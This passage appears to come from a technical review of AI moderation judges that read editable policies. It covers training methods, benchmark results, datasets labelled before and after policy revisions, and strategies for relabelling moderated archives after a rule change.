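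Here the answer "true" means a violation, s is the judge's score for that answer, and m is a margin that the team chooses. Training adjusts the judge's weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose the margin is 1, and the judge scores "true" at 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.9 under the passing one. The gap is 0.1, so the loss is 0.9. If the judge becomes more likely to flag the image under either policy, and the scores rise to 3.0 and 2.9, the loss is still 0.9. The loss falls only if the gap widens, and because the image is identical in both prompts, the judge can widen the gap only by using the difference between the policies. The loss reaches zero when the gap is 1 or more.

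A wide gap does not guarantee two correct verdicts. Scores of 3.0 and 1.5 satisfy the margin, but the judge might block the image in both cases. The full training objective therefore adds three other terms:

L = L_CE + λ₁L_label + λ₂L_pair + λ₃L_cat

L_CE rewards the exact answer text, L_label pushes the judge towards the correct verdict for each prompt, and L_cat rewards naming the right category of violation. The λ values set how much each term counts, and moderate changes to them made little difference to the results.

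The pair loss made a large difference. The larger judge's average F1 was 72.9 after the first stage alone. Training on the pairs raised it to 76.9 with the pair loss but lowered it to 59.2 without the pair loss. It is not obvious why the extra examples did harm on their own.

The next table covers the larger judge, the model it started from, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was the best of the existing models. The held-out policies are those the judge never saw in training.

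| Judge | F1, familiar policies | PSS, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | PSS, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, first stage only | 87.8 | 83.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, both stages | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B has an F1 of 76.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 72.1, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark. The model it started from scored 20.6 and 4.8. PolicyShiftGuard-7B takes about 0.16 seconds per image, while Gemini takes about 6. The second training stage raised the Policy Shift Score by 12.9 points on held-out policies but lowered it by 9.3 points on familiar ones, so a platform that never changes its rules would be better off without that stage.

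### A held-out policy that reverses the rule

F1 fell from 86.8 on familiar policies to 67.0 on held-out ones, which is the best available measure of how much worse a trained judge performs on rules it has not seen. A single policy accounts for about half of that fall.

The policy for a bank's identity checks accepts only images that show an identity document or bank card, and it blocks everything else as invalid input. Every privacy policy in the training data blocks identity documents. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on only 15.3 percent of the 150 cases under the bank's policy. The correct answer was apparently always to block, because a small model that never correctly blocked anything in this half of the benchmark scored 0 percent on the same cases. PolicyShiftGuard-7B therefore passed about 85 percent of the images that it should have rejected.

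Excluding this policy and recalculating from the published accuracies and category counts for the other six risk categories raises PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy on held-out policies from 69.9 percent to 79.5, and its F1 from 67 to roughly 76. Gemini's accuracy falls from 78.3 percent to 75.9, because Gemini got 92 percent of the bank cases right. The small trained judge therefore did better than Gemini when the new policy rearranged familiar prohibitions, but far worse when the policy reversed one.

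A few amendments reverse a rule completely. For example, a forum might turn a section that bans advertisements into a marketplace that allows only advertisements. A judge with counterfactual training might still remove the advertisements, because every policy in its training treated them the same way.

The test is also easier than a real amendment because the held-out policies use the same recorded facts as the training policies, such as whether an image shows alcohol or a tattoo. They combine those facts differently, but the judge has already been trained to detect them. A new clause about something that no training policy mentions would probably be harder, and the benchmark has no such case.

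### Naming the violated clause

A judge can also learn to tie each verdict to a particular rule. Li and colleagues found in a deletion test that judges often keep flagging content after the rule against it is deleted, so they built a judge called the Latent Policy Guardrail. It receives a numbered list of rules and returns either "safe" or a verdict that cites a rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3", which they call policy anchoring. Training penalises the judge for citing the wrong rule as well as for reaching the wrong verdict, which should discourage it from flagging content just because it seems harmful.

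Li and colleagues trained the judge on 40,000 records, each with a different list of rules. The list for an unsafe item always includes the rule it violates. A larger model wrote out the reasoning for each record, first about the user's intent and then about the relevant rules. The judge learned to compress that reasoning into ten internal steps that it never writes out, so it takes 0.75 seconds per item on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B when it reasons in full.

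The judge scored an F1 of 96.9 percent on GuardSet-X, a benchmark from the same source as some of its training data. The more informative test is a version of the DynaBench benchmark in which Li and colleagues shuffled the rules and added cases with the violated rule deleted. The judge's accuracy there was 72.2 percent, slightly above the 71.8 percent of DynaGuard-8B, which is twice its size and had done very badly on deletions. On PolicyGuardBench, which the judge had not been trained on, its F1 was 77.9 percent, about the same as the smaller DynaGuard's 77.0 and well below GPT-4o's 87.8.

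The ablation study removes loss terms and internal reasoning steps, so it does not separate the effect of naming the clause from the effect of varying the rule lists. Naming the clause may matter more for checking verdicts than for accuracy. If the forum repeals rule 7, it can search its records for every post the judge removed under that rule. A simple program can also detect when the judge cites a rule that is no longer on the list.

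This works only for "unsafe" verdicts. A judge that overlooks a new ban returns "safe" and cites no rule, so its records don't show the error. SingGuard's slow mode does better because it marks every rule as hit, not hit or not applicable before it reaches a verdict. That takes 7.28 seconds per item instead of 0.43, which is reasonable for an audit but not for every post.

A written reason is also weak evidence of how the judge decided. Bai and colleagues were concerned that after ordinary training, SingGuard would choose "safe" or "unsafe" in its first word and then use the reasoning to justify that choice. They therefore added a round of reinforcement learning and left the first word out of the update. Four fifths of the reward depended on the final verdict and one fifth on citing the right rule. The extra training raised the slow mode's accuracy on the policy-change test from 70.9 to 74.2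 percent.

The two studies found opposite effects of reasoning on accuracy. Slow mode beat fast mode by 2.2 points on SingGuard's test, but the version of PolicyShiftGuard-7B that reasoned before answering had an average F1 of 64.6, against 76.9 for the version that answered directly. The amount of training may explain the difference, since SingGuard learned from more than a million examples of reasoning, whereas the reasoning version of PolicyShiftGuard started from 3,000. For image policies with short, explicit rules, there may also be little to reason about once the judge has recognised what the image shows.

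### How OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the two models' scores on three tests. In the hardest, the model receives several policies at once and classifies each text under all of them. OpenAI counts a text as correct only if the model's answers match the golden set's trusted labels for every policy.

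| Model | Multi-policy accuracy (%) | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

A judge can be fairly accurate on each policy and still have a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3 percent. If its errors on different policies were independent, it would get that score with about 86 percent accuracy on each of five policies, or about 93 percent on each of ten. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the score is useful mainly for comparing models. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 13.8 points higher than the gpt-oss model it came from, which suggests that training a model to read policies helps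 a good deal.

The F1 scores are closer together. For the 2022 set, OpenAI used its own internal policies and adapted one of them "to account for subsequent changes", presumably because the current text no longer matched the old labels. This was sensible, since the models would otherwise have lost points for following the newer rule.

None of the three tests has a model judge the same text before and after a policy edit, so they measure how well the models interpret policies but not how reliably an amendment changes their verdicts. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can include language that does not reflect the policy they were given. This could mislead a moderator who reads the reasoning to check whether a new clause took effect.

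A dedicated classifier can still beat these models given enough good labels, and OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the effort for "more complex risks". It doesn't list those risks, but they are probably the ones where thousands of decided cases can convey what a short policy text cannot.

### Is editing the text enough?

Bai and colleagues write that teams can add or revise rules without retraining SingGuard, and Li and colleagues designed their judge for the same purpose. This is true in the narrow sense that the judge accepts the new text and many of its verdicts change, which a fixed-policy classifier cannot do.

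The measured failure rates are still too high for a platform to revise its policy without checking the judge's verdicts. SingGuard missed 43 percent of new bans in its own developers' test. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got at least one verdict wrong in about 28 percent of policy pairs, and it failed almost completely on the policy that reversed a familiar rule. Real policies may well be harder to apply than PolicyShiftGuard's, which are short, structured and mostly in English. The paper acknowledges that it did not cover long or legalistic policies. Bai and colleagues add that ambiguous or conflicting rules can still produce inconsistent verdicts.

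Retraining can also take little compute. PolicyShiftGuard's second stage used 3,816 prompts and took less than an hour on four GPUs. A platform could edit the policy text on the day an amendment takes effect, then write pairs of examples that fall just inside and just outside the new clause and run a short round of training with the pair loss. Most of the work would be writing and checking those pairs. The team would also have to retest the rest of the policy, since the same kind of training lowered PolicyShiftGuard-7B's scores on the policies it had already been trained on.

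A platform can skip retraining if the edited text alone leads the judge to the right verdict on nearly all of the affected test posts. Retraining is much more worthwhile when an amendment reverses an old rule or bans something that most people consider harmless. Until the judge is retrained, it would be wise to have people review the posts that the new clause covers.

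## A platform dataset labelled before and after a policy change

When a team retrains its judge after an amendment, the model's weights encode the new policy, as they did the old one. CaseLaw, a method Lu and colleagues developed at Xiaohongshu, keeps the policy out of the weights. It decides each post by looking up similar posts that moderators have already decided, and a team updates the policy by relabelling those earlier posts. To test it, the researchers built a dataset in which every post has one label from before a policy revision and one from after.

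### The posts and the exemptions

The dataset, MFO-RedNotes, contains 50,000 public posts about hostility between men and women, with their text, hashtags, images and videos. Twenty expert moderators gave each post one of four risk levels. Safe posts are neutral or factual, and low-risk posts discuss a sensitive subject with restraint. Mid-risk posts set men and women against each other through framing or implication, and high-risk posts contain abuse, hate speech or deliberate provocation.

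The revision adds four exemptions, each of which lowers the risk level of the posts that meet it:

- posts about painful feelings without antagonism, such as missing someone or failing to find a partner
- constructive posts, such as an account of how a couple came to understand each other
- legal information or advice on avoiding risks, provided the post does not connect it to real events or public controversies
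- factual posts about one specific person that do not generalise to men or women as a group

These exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the dataset. A keyword search could not apply them. In one post that Lu and colleagues reproduce, a woman writes that a man slapped her when she wanted to get out of his car, and then asks whether all men are like that. Her account of one man might fall under the last exemption, but her question probably disqualifies the post.

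The posts and moderators are real, but content-safety experts wrote the exemptions to "simulate a realistic policy-change scenario" rather than taking them from a recorded change to Xiaohongshu's rules. Because the exemptions only lower risk levels, the dataset can't show how a judge responds to a new ban.

The moderators worked in five rounds. In each, a random tenth of the labels went through double-blind review, and the team relabelled the batch unless agreement exceeded 95 percent. That is a demanding standard for this subject. When Majumdar and colleagues labelled Bluesky posts, most of their annotators' disagreements were about rude, intolerant or threatening content.

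The moderators seem to have added exemptions to the original labels rather than relabelling every post, so most old labelling mistakes would not look like effects of the revision.

### A vote among past cases

CaseLaw first runs a model called NoteCap, which turns a post into a structured record. The record holds six to eight quoted passages that may carry risk, a summary of the main claim, the topic and subtopic, and the type of expression, such as a complaint. NoteCap learned this format from 100,000 annotated posts. Its training did not target the risk levels of any particular policy, so the team does not have to update it when the policy changes.

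A second model converts the record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is close to the embeddings of similar posts. CaseLaw then retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000 decided posts. Each case i has its own similarity threshold τᵢ, which is higher for cases where the risk is only implied. The case votes if its similarity sᵢ to the new post reaches that threshold. The number of votes for a risk level ℓ at time t is

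n(ℓ) = number of retrieved cases with sᵢ ≥ τᵢ and yᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = ℓ

where yᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the case's current label. The level with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

Suppose a man writes that he misses his former girlfriend and that he drove her away. CaseLaw finds 16 cases, 11 of which count toward the vote. Seven are labelled mid-risk and four safe, so the verdict is "mid-risk". After the revision, moderators apply the first exemption to five of the seven mid-risk cases and relabel them as safe. The next time CaseLaw judges the post, the vote is nine to two for "safe". If the moderators had found and relabelled only one of the five, the verdict would still have been "mid-risk", by six votes to five.

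A missed flip in CaseLaw can therefore come from a case that nobody relabelled, which a moderator can find and correct. The stored cases also make it possible to trace a verdict back to the posts that decided it. (How a platform finds the cases that an amendment affects is a problem of its own.)

CaseLaw has very little jitter. When Lu and colleagues ran NoteCap five times on the same 5,000 posts, each post's five nearest cases were the same every time. When they replaced NoteCap with each of three large general models, the nearest cases changed for between 8 and 23 percent of posts.

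### Losses after the revision

Lu and colleagues compared CaseLaw with five other judges:

- a general model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with only the policy in its prompt
- Llama Guard, with its own safety categories mapped to the four risk levels
- Qwen3.5 with retrieved examples from a library that stayed the same after the revision
- Qwen3.5 after further training on the labelled posts (fine-tuning)
- Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier that also reads retrieved examples

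The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged so that each risk level counts equally. Recall for a level is the share of posts at that level that the judge identifies. The averages for the first three judges are calculated from the published scores for each level.

| Judge | Precision, old policy | Precision, revised policy | Recall, old policy | Recall, revised policy | Changed posts judged correctly (estimate) |
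|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text only | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 31 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 50.1 | 15 |
| Old examples | 64.9 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 53.8 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 | 22 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 | 16 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 79 |

CaseLaw lost less than 2 points on either measure, while fine-tuning and Class-RAG lost 11 to 14. CaseLaw was already about 5 points ahead of Class-RAG under the old policy, and the revision widened the gap to about 17.

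The model with only the policy text lost about 4 points, the smallest loss among the other judges, but it also started with the lowest score. A judge that picked one of the four levels at random would lose no points, because it would score about 25 percent under both policies.

Lu and colleagues report results by risk level and do not separate the posts whose labels changed from the rest, so readers cannot count the missed label changes. About 1,000 of the 5,000 test posts should have a new label, and CaseLaw gave the wrong verdict on roughly 860 posts. It could therefore have made anywhere from 14 percent of the required changes, if all its errors fell on the changed posts, to all of them, if none did.

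The last column narrows this down with an assumption, which is that each judge did as well on the unchanged posts as it had done on all posts under the old policy. If a₀ is its recall before the revision and a₁ its recall after, its accuracy on the changed fifth is

(a₁ − 0.8a₀) ÷ 0.2

This treats average recall as accuracy, which is exact only if the four levels are equally common. They probably were close to equally common under the old policy, since the published scores on the validation posts imply that about a quarter of those posts were safe. The estimate is also sensitive to any accuracy a judge lost on the unchanged posts, and should be four points higher for each point lost.

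Even so, a gap between 79 percent and 31 percent is hard to dismiss. It does not show that the method itself follows amendments better, because the judges had different information. CaseLaw's library received the revised labels, which would cover about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases if the changes are spread evenly. The judge with old examples received none, by design. Lu and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels or edited Class-RAG's library.

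The estimates suggest that they did neither, or that it did little good. Fine-tuning and Class-RAG come out at 22 and 16 percent, close to the 15 percent of Llama Guard, whose weights did not change. A judge can reach such figures without applying the revision, because some of its mistakes under the old policy happen to match the new labels. The comparison lacks a model fine-tuned again on the revised labels. Adding one need not take much compute, since Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, trained their original version, which is smaller than Qwen3.5, in less than 3.5 GPU hours.

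Editing the library might not have been enough to correct Class-RAG's verdicts. Its classifier reads the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues tested how closely it follows the examples by reversing every label in the library. It switched to "unsafe" on 99.49 percent of the safe prompts but to "safe" on only 12.29 percent of the unsafe ones, which they attribute to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model. An amendment made of exemptions requires switches from "unsafe" to "safe", which Class-RAG rarely made. Reversing all the labels is a harsher test than an exemption, though, since it requires the judge to pass plainly sexual or violent prompts. CaseLaw has no language model between the labels and the verdict, so it does not have this bias.

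The results for high-risk posts cover some of the posts whose labels did not change. The exemptions only lower labels, so every post that is high-risk after the revision was high-risk before it. CaseLaw's recall on high-risk posts fell from 90.1 to 83.8 percent, and missed flips can't be the reason. Perhaps the relabelled cases now outvote the others on nearby posts that do not qualify for an exemption, which would cause dangerous spurious flips. But Llama Guard's recall on high-risk posts also fell, from 60.3 to 49.3 percent, so the exemptions may have removed the easier posts from that level and left the harder ones.

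An amendment that moves labels in one direction also unbalances the library. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues found that CaseLaw's average F1 fell from 83.8 to 81.8 percent when the most common label had twice as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.3 percent when it had eight times as many. If the library started with 10,000 cases at each level and the exemptions moved 8,000 cases from the other levels to "safe", that level would have about two and a half times as many cases as each of the others. One such revision does little harm, but a platform that keeps adding exemptions would have to keep adding riskier cases to keep the library balanced.

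All of this evidence comes from one platform and one subject, and the same researchers created the method, the dataset and the revision. An independent test would be valuable, but the paper doesn't link to the posts.

### Other data with two sets of labels

A larger dataset from Tencent covers the opposite kind of policy change. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 680,000 advertisements and five new policies, which ban things such as fake countdowns and promises of exam shortcuts. The older advertisements were labelled only under the earlier policies, so some that break a new rule are marked compliant.

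Training on the outdated labels made Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B worse at catching violations of the new policies. It caught 54.1 percent of them without any training on Tencent's data, but only 44.3 percent after training on the old labels, at about the same precision. After training on the new examples alone, it caught 74.8 percent, but only 43.2 percent of violations of the old policies, compared with 85.8 percent for the model trained on the old labels. Ji and colleagues did better on both sets of policies by having models debate the old labels and correct them during training. But their data do not include human labels for the same advertisement under both sets of policies.

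They also simulated a policy change with ToxiCN MM, a public dataset of 12,000 Chinese memes, by treating one of its existing categories as newly banned. Any dataset with several categories can be used this way, but only to simulate adding a whole category, and most policy changes are smaller.

*CoPE* (2025) uses policies that its developers wrote in several versions to train a judge that reads policies. Each of seven subjects has a moderate policy and four variations, from highly permissive to extremely strict, each with its own labelled data. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), annotators relabelled images from an existing dataset under Google's policies, and some images previously labelled "violence" no longer counted as violations. However, this compares two organisations' rules, not two versions of one rule.

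The Turkish hate speech data in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) are a closer example of a real clarification. At first, annotators marked many offensive texts as neutral despite their profanity and mockery. The researchers then wrote a fuller guideline with examples of edge cases, and the annotators labelled the data again. Both guidelines are public, so someone could give each one to an AI judge and check whether its verdicts shift the way the annotators' did.

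Labels can change considerably even without a policy change. *Digital Guardians* (2025) rechecked a test set of 1,592 German newspaper comments under unchanged guidelines. Annotators reviewed the 314 comments where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the existing label, and sided with GPT-4o in about 64 percent of them. This changed roughly one label in eight across the test set and raised the share labelled as hate speech from 20.7 to 25.2 percent. A dataset meant to show the effect of a policy change therefore needs a control, such as a sample that annotators label again under the old policy.

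Court decisions are a large and neglected source of labels made under old rules. *NitiBench+* compared the statutes cited in 156,650 decisions with the text in force on September 1, 2026, and found that the law had since changed for 50.7 percent of the decisions.

The best candidate for relabelling after a content policy change is probably *HateModerate* (2023), a public dataset that matches hateful and non-hateful examples to 41 guidelines in Facebook's hate speech policy as of November 23, 2022. Meta loosened that policy in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that users may now call gay people mentally ill, but that Holocaust denial remains banned. Nobody appears to have relabelled the dataset under the new policy yet. Doing so would pair a real policy change with public examples, and annotators could start with the guidelines that changed because each example is matched to a guideline.

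## Choosing which old records to relabel

Unlike HateModerate, most archives don't link each example to a guideline. When a forum with years of moderated posts amends its policy, the labels on those posts still reflect the old version. A small share of the labels no longer match the new policy, and nothing in the archive shows which ones.

The forum has four options. The one that takes the least work is to leave the labels unchanged and record which policy version each was made under. The archive then remains an accurate record of past decisions, and a policy-conditioned judge, unlike a fixed-policy classifier, can still learn from it if each training prompt pairs the old label with the old policy text.

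The forum can also relabel everything, which often takes more than one pass. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The team wrote guidelines in advance and trained its own annotators, but the annotators kept finding edge cases. The team had to revise class names and definitions midway, and then needed to review the earliest labels again.

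A third option is to discard the old labels and collect new ones. This makes sense when an amendment rewrites most of the policy, but after a small amendment it throws away labels that are nearly all still correct. Discarding only the records that cite the amended clause wastes fewer labels, but it leaves a classifier with few or no examples of what that clause prohibits.

The last option is to relabel only the records that the amendment touches. The difficulty is finding them.

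### Storing what each label depended on

Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, proposes a way to find these records without rereading the archive. The method treats a policy as a program Q that takes a record z and returns a label. The affected records are those for which the old and new programs disagree:

Dᐞ = {z : Qₜ(z) ≠ Qₜ₊₁(z)}

The program is a graph. Simple conditions, such as "the amount exceeds 5,000", are at the bottom. AND, OR and NOT operators combine them, and the top of the graph gives the label. Each record stores its label and the label's provenance, which lists the conditions and operators that the label depended on, their values and the source data behind them. An index lists the records that depend on each condition.

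When someone revises the policy, the software compares the two graphs and lists the parts that differ. It then looks up the records that depend on those parts and applies two tests to each. The first is whether the revision changes the condition's result for that record. If the limit falls from 5,000 to 3,000, only amounts between the two give a different result. The second is whether an unchanged part of the policy already settles the outcome. An AND stays false if one of its unchanged inputs is false, and an OR stays true if one of its unchanged inputs is true.

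If such an operator blocks every route from the changed parts to the top of the graph, the label cannot change, and the software certifies the record as stable. It re-evaluates all the others under the new policy, though many of them will keep their labels. Lamaakal proves that this procedure finds exactly the affected records if every certificate is correct.

The forum could apply the same logic. Suppose a post violates its policy if it sells a weapon or contains a slur, and an amendment exempts kitchen knives. The amendment doesn't affect posts that sell no weapon, and a post that sells a kitchen knife and contains a slur still violates the policy because of the slur. The forum only needs to recheck posts whose sole violation was selling a weapon.

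Rechecking a post against only the revised clause works only if the old record lists every clause the post violated. A judge that stops at the first violation might record a knife but not a slur in the same post. If the policy is then revised to allow kitchen knives, a moderator who checks only the type of knife would wrongly clear the post. Moderators therefore have to recheck that judge's records against the whole policy.

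A new ban is much harder to handle because no old label depended on a clause that didn't exist, so the index has no list for it. Lamaakal's method instead uses the nearest surviving part of the graph above the insertion. For the forum, that is the OR at the top, on which every label depends. The software can certify the old labels of posts that already violate another clause, but every allowed post becomes a candidate for re-evaluation.

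### What the experiments found

Lamaakal tested the method on four collections: 6.4 million synthetic mobile payments, 299,285 census records, 2.5 million network connections and 169,343 academic papers linked by citations. The policies were artificial rules over the recorded data. Lamaakal revised these rules by moving a threshold, adding or removing a condition, swapping AND for OR, or changing a relation between records. After each revision, a predictive model had to learn the new labels. The table shows averages over the four collections and five kinds of revision.

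| Method | Accuracy | Affected records recovered | Archive reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |
| Re-evaluate a random selection | 88.8% | 71.1% | 14.7% | 210 s |
| Select by provenance, then retrain fully | 92.1% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 515 s |
| Select by provenance, then update the model | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |
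| Know the affected records in advance | 92.6% | 100% | 10.8% | 154 s |

The full method came within half a point of complete relabelling while re-evaluating about a seventh of the archive. The last step saves part of the time by updating the existing model on the changed records plus a sample of the certified ones. Sampling 2 to 5 percent of the certified records was enough to keep the model from losing what it had learned about records the revision didn't affect.

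The 94.6 percent recovery is lower than the theory predicts. Lamaakal explains that a working system may store provenance in a compressed or approximate form, which can omit a dependency. Without the stability certificates, recovery rose to 98.4 percent and the share of records reprocessed rose to 38.9 percent, so the certificates were apparently excluding some records that had changed. In an archive of a million records with 10.8 percent affected, 94.6 percent recovery would leave about 5,800 outdated labels.

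Another figure in that column, 71.1 percent, is hard to believe because a random 14.7 percent of the archive should contain about 14.7 percent of the affected records. The column may measure something else, such as how often the updated model is right about affected records. In that case, the 94.6 percent isn't the share of affected records that the method found either. The figures for accuracy and the amount of reprocessing are safer to rely on.

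The savings also depend on what share of the records the revision affects. Updates were more than eight times faster than full relabelling when 5 percent of the records were affected, but hardly faster when 90 percent were. Provenance and other saved information needed storage equal to only about 6 percent of the training data, and about 10 percent after twelve versions of the policy.

For a content platform, the main limitation is that a program could evaluate nearly all of these rules, such as whether a payment exceeds 5,000. Deciding whether a post quotes a slur "in order to report abuse" takes interpretation. Lamaakal sends people the cases that a program can't settle, and tested ways to choose them. With 32 human labels, picking the most uncertain cases within the affected region gave a class-averaged F1 score of 89.2 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when picking them from the whole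 archive and 83.5 percent when picking at random.

Many platforms also won't have recorded which clauses their older decisions relied on. When only 40 percent of this provenance was available, a version of the method that guessed the rest found about 83 percent of the affected records. The safe alternative is to re-evaluate every record whose provenance is missing.

### A million records

Suppose the forum's archive holds 1,000,000 posts, and 40,000 of them are recorded as violating the ban on weapon sales. An amendment exempts kitchen knives and extends the ban to pepper spray. As a result, 10,000 of the 40,000 posts are now allowed, and 4,800 of the other 960,000 now violate the policy. A moderator can review 120 posts an hour.

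| Plan | Posts read | Hours | Knife posts corrected | Pepper-spray posts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,000,000 | 8,333 | 10,000 | 4,800 |
| Read the 4 percent | 40,000 | 333 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Read the 4 percent and a random 6,000 of the rest | 46,000 | 383 | 10,000 | About 30 |
| Add a search that returns 20,000 posts | 66,000 | 550 | 10,000 | About 4,000 |

Reading the 4 percent of records that cite the clause corrects the labels on every knife post but on no pepper-spray posts. The old policy allowed pepper spray, so nobody flagged those posts and their records don't cite the clause. If the amendment had only widened the ban, the forum would have spent 333 hours on this reading and only confirmed that 40,000 violating posts still violate the policy.

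The random sample corrects few posts, but it lets the forum estimate how many violations remain. Finding 30 violations in 6,000 posts suggests about 4,800 in the remaining 960,000, with a likely range of roughly 3,300 to 6,900. With a sample of only 250 posts, the forum would find no violations 29 percent of the time and might conclude that the amendment had no effect outside the cited records.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) found a similar problem with an AI labeller, which missed 55 percent of the postings it should have marked. All the bias in the study's results came from these misses and none from wrongly marked postings. Misses are hard to measure because they are scattered through the large unmarked group. In that data, a random sample of 250 would contain about 18 of them. The forum's pepper-spray posts are about 14 times rarer.

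Moderators' mistakes matter more when violations are this rare. If moderators wrongly mark 1 percent of allowed posts as violating, the sample will contain about 60 false alarms and 30 real violations, and the estimate will be three times too high. A second moderator can reread all 90 flagged posts in under an hour. The moderators should also label each sampled post under both versions of the policy, or they will mistake old labeling errors for effects of the amendment.

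Once the forum knows that thousands of posts are affected, it can search for them by keyword and by similarity to known examples, as *Case as Judge* (2026) describes for Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw library. It can then use the random sample to estimate how many the search missed. If the search also returned 25 of the 30 violations in the sample, it probably found about 83 percent of all such posts, though with so few examples the true figure could be from 65 to 94 percent. At 83 percent, about 800 pepper-spray posts would keep their old label, and the forum would have used less than 7 percent of the hours a full pass requires.

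YouTube has both tightened and relaxed its rules on swearing in videos that earn advertising money. After it tightened them in November 2022, Kotaku Australia's *gaming youtube is in turmoil thanks to new violence and profanity rules* (2023) reported that YouTube was apparently applying the new standard to older videos, any of which could now break it. YouTube later relaxed the rule on strong language at the start of a video. According to Search Engine Journal, it then re-reviewed videos that had lost advertising for that reason and restored advertising on some of them. When it relaxed the rule, YouTube could start from its own list of penalised videos.

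### Relabelling with the judge under test

An AI judge could read the whole archive for much less. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), comparing three language models and labelling 11,451 tweets with one of them cost less than $0.70. A forum would pay much more than that, because its judge has to read a long policy with every post, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of 8,333 hours of human work.

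However, the new labels will be wrong wherever the judge misses a verdict change. A judge that missed 43 percent of new bans, as SingGuard did, would leave 2,064 of the 4,800 pepper-spray posts marked "allowed", and those labels would carry the new policy's version stamp.

The errors then pass to the judge's successor. Suppose the forum tests two candidates on these labels. One copies the old judge exactly, so it agrees with all 4,800 labels, but only 57 percent of its verdicts are correct. The other judges every post correctly, so it agrees with only 57 percent of the labels. The test will favour the copy. Training the successor on the same labels also teaches it to repeat the old judge's mistakes.

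The clearest measurement of this effect comes from *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026), a paper on models that predict where a person in a picture is looking. Two small models that learned from machine-made labels had errors of 0.303 and 0.325 against human annotations, but only 0.174 and 0.172 against labels of the same kind they had learned from. The lower errors make them look better than a model that learned from human annotations, which had an error of 0.210.

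Research on search engines shows a related distortion. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a search system that Clarke and Dietz built to exploit the language model grading its results. The system scored consistently higher under the model's grades than under human ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) calls training on such grades a "self-reinforcing loop", but notes that the size of these biases and how they combine are largely unknown. No published study appears to have measured the effect on moderation labels after a policy amendment.

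Machine labels can still be useful for training. In the study of cybersecurity tweets, classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels had F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than those trained on as many machine labels. Using all 11,451 machine labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. But extra labels mainly help when errors are scattered, and missed flips are concentrated on the posts that the amendment was meant to change. A larger set of labels from the same judge will contain more missed flips on those posts.

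### Checking the judge against a random human sample

The safeguard is to have people label a random sample of the archive under the new policy and keep that sample out of training. Both the judge that did the relabelling and any successor can then be tested against the same human labels.

The sample has to be random because the common shortcut of reviewing only disagreements fails after an amendment. In *Digital Guardians*, people reviewed only the comments where GPT-4o disagreed with the existing label. This finds old mistakes efficiently when the policy hasn't changed, but a judge that ignores an amendment agrees with the old label, so people would never see the posts whose verdicts should have flipped. In *CoPE*, a model rewords the policy, the system labels the same items under both wordings, and people review only the mismatches. This is a good way to find unclear clauses, but the judge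 can miss the same flip under both wordings.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models to decide which items in two logic datasets people should recheck. The method depends on the models rarely calling a correct item wrong, and the paper recommends testing that assumption on a small calibration set before using the method with a new model or dataset.

The people labelling the sample should not see the judge's verdict before forming their own opinion. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that people who see the machine's answer first tend to agree with it even when it is wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that a model's suggested labels can lower human accuracy when they are wrong. A labeller who sees "allowed" beside a pepper-spray post may well approve it out of habit, since that was the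 right answer until the amendment.

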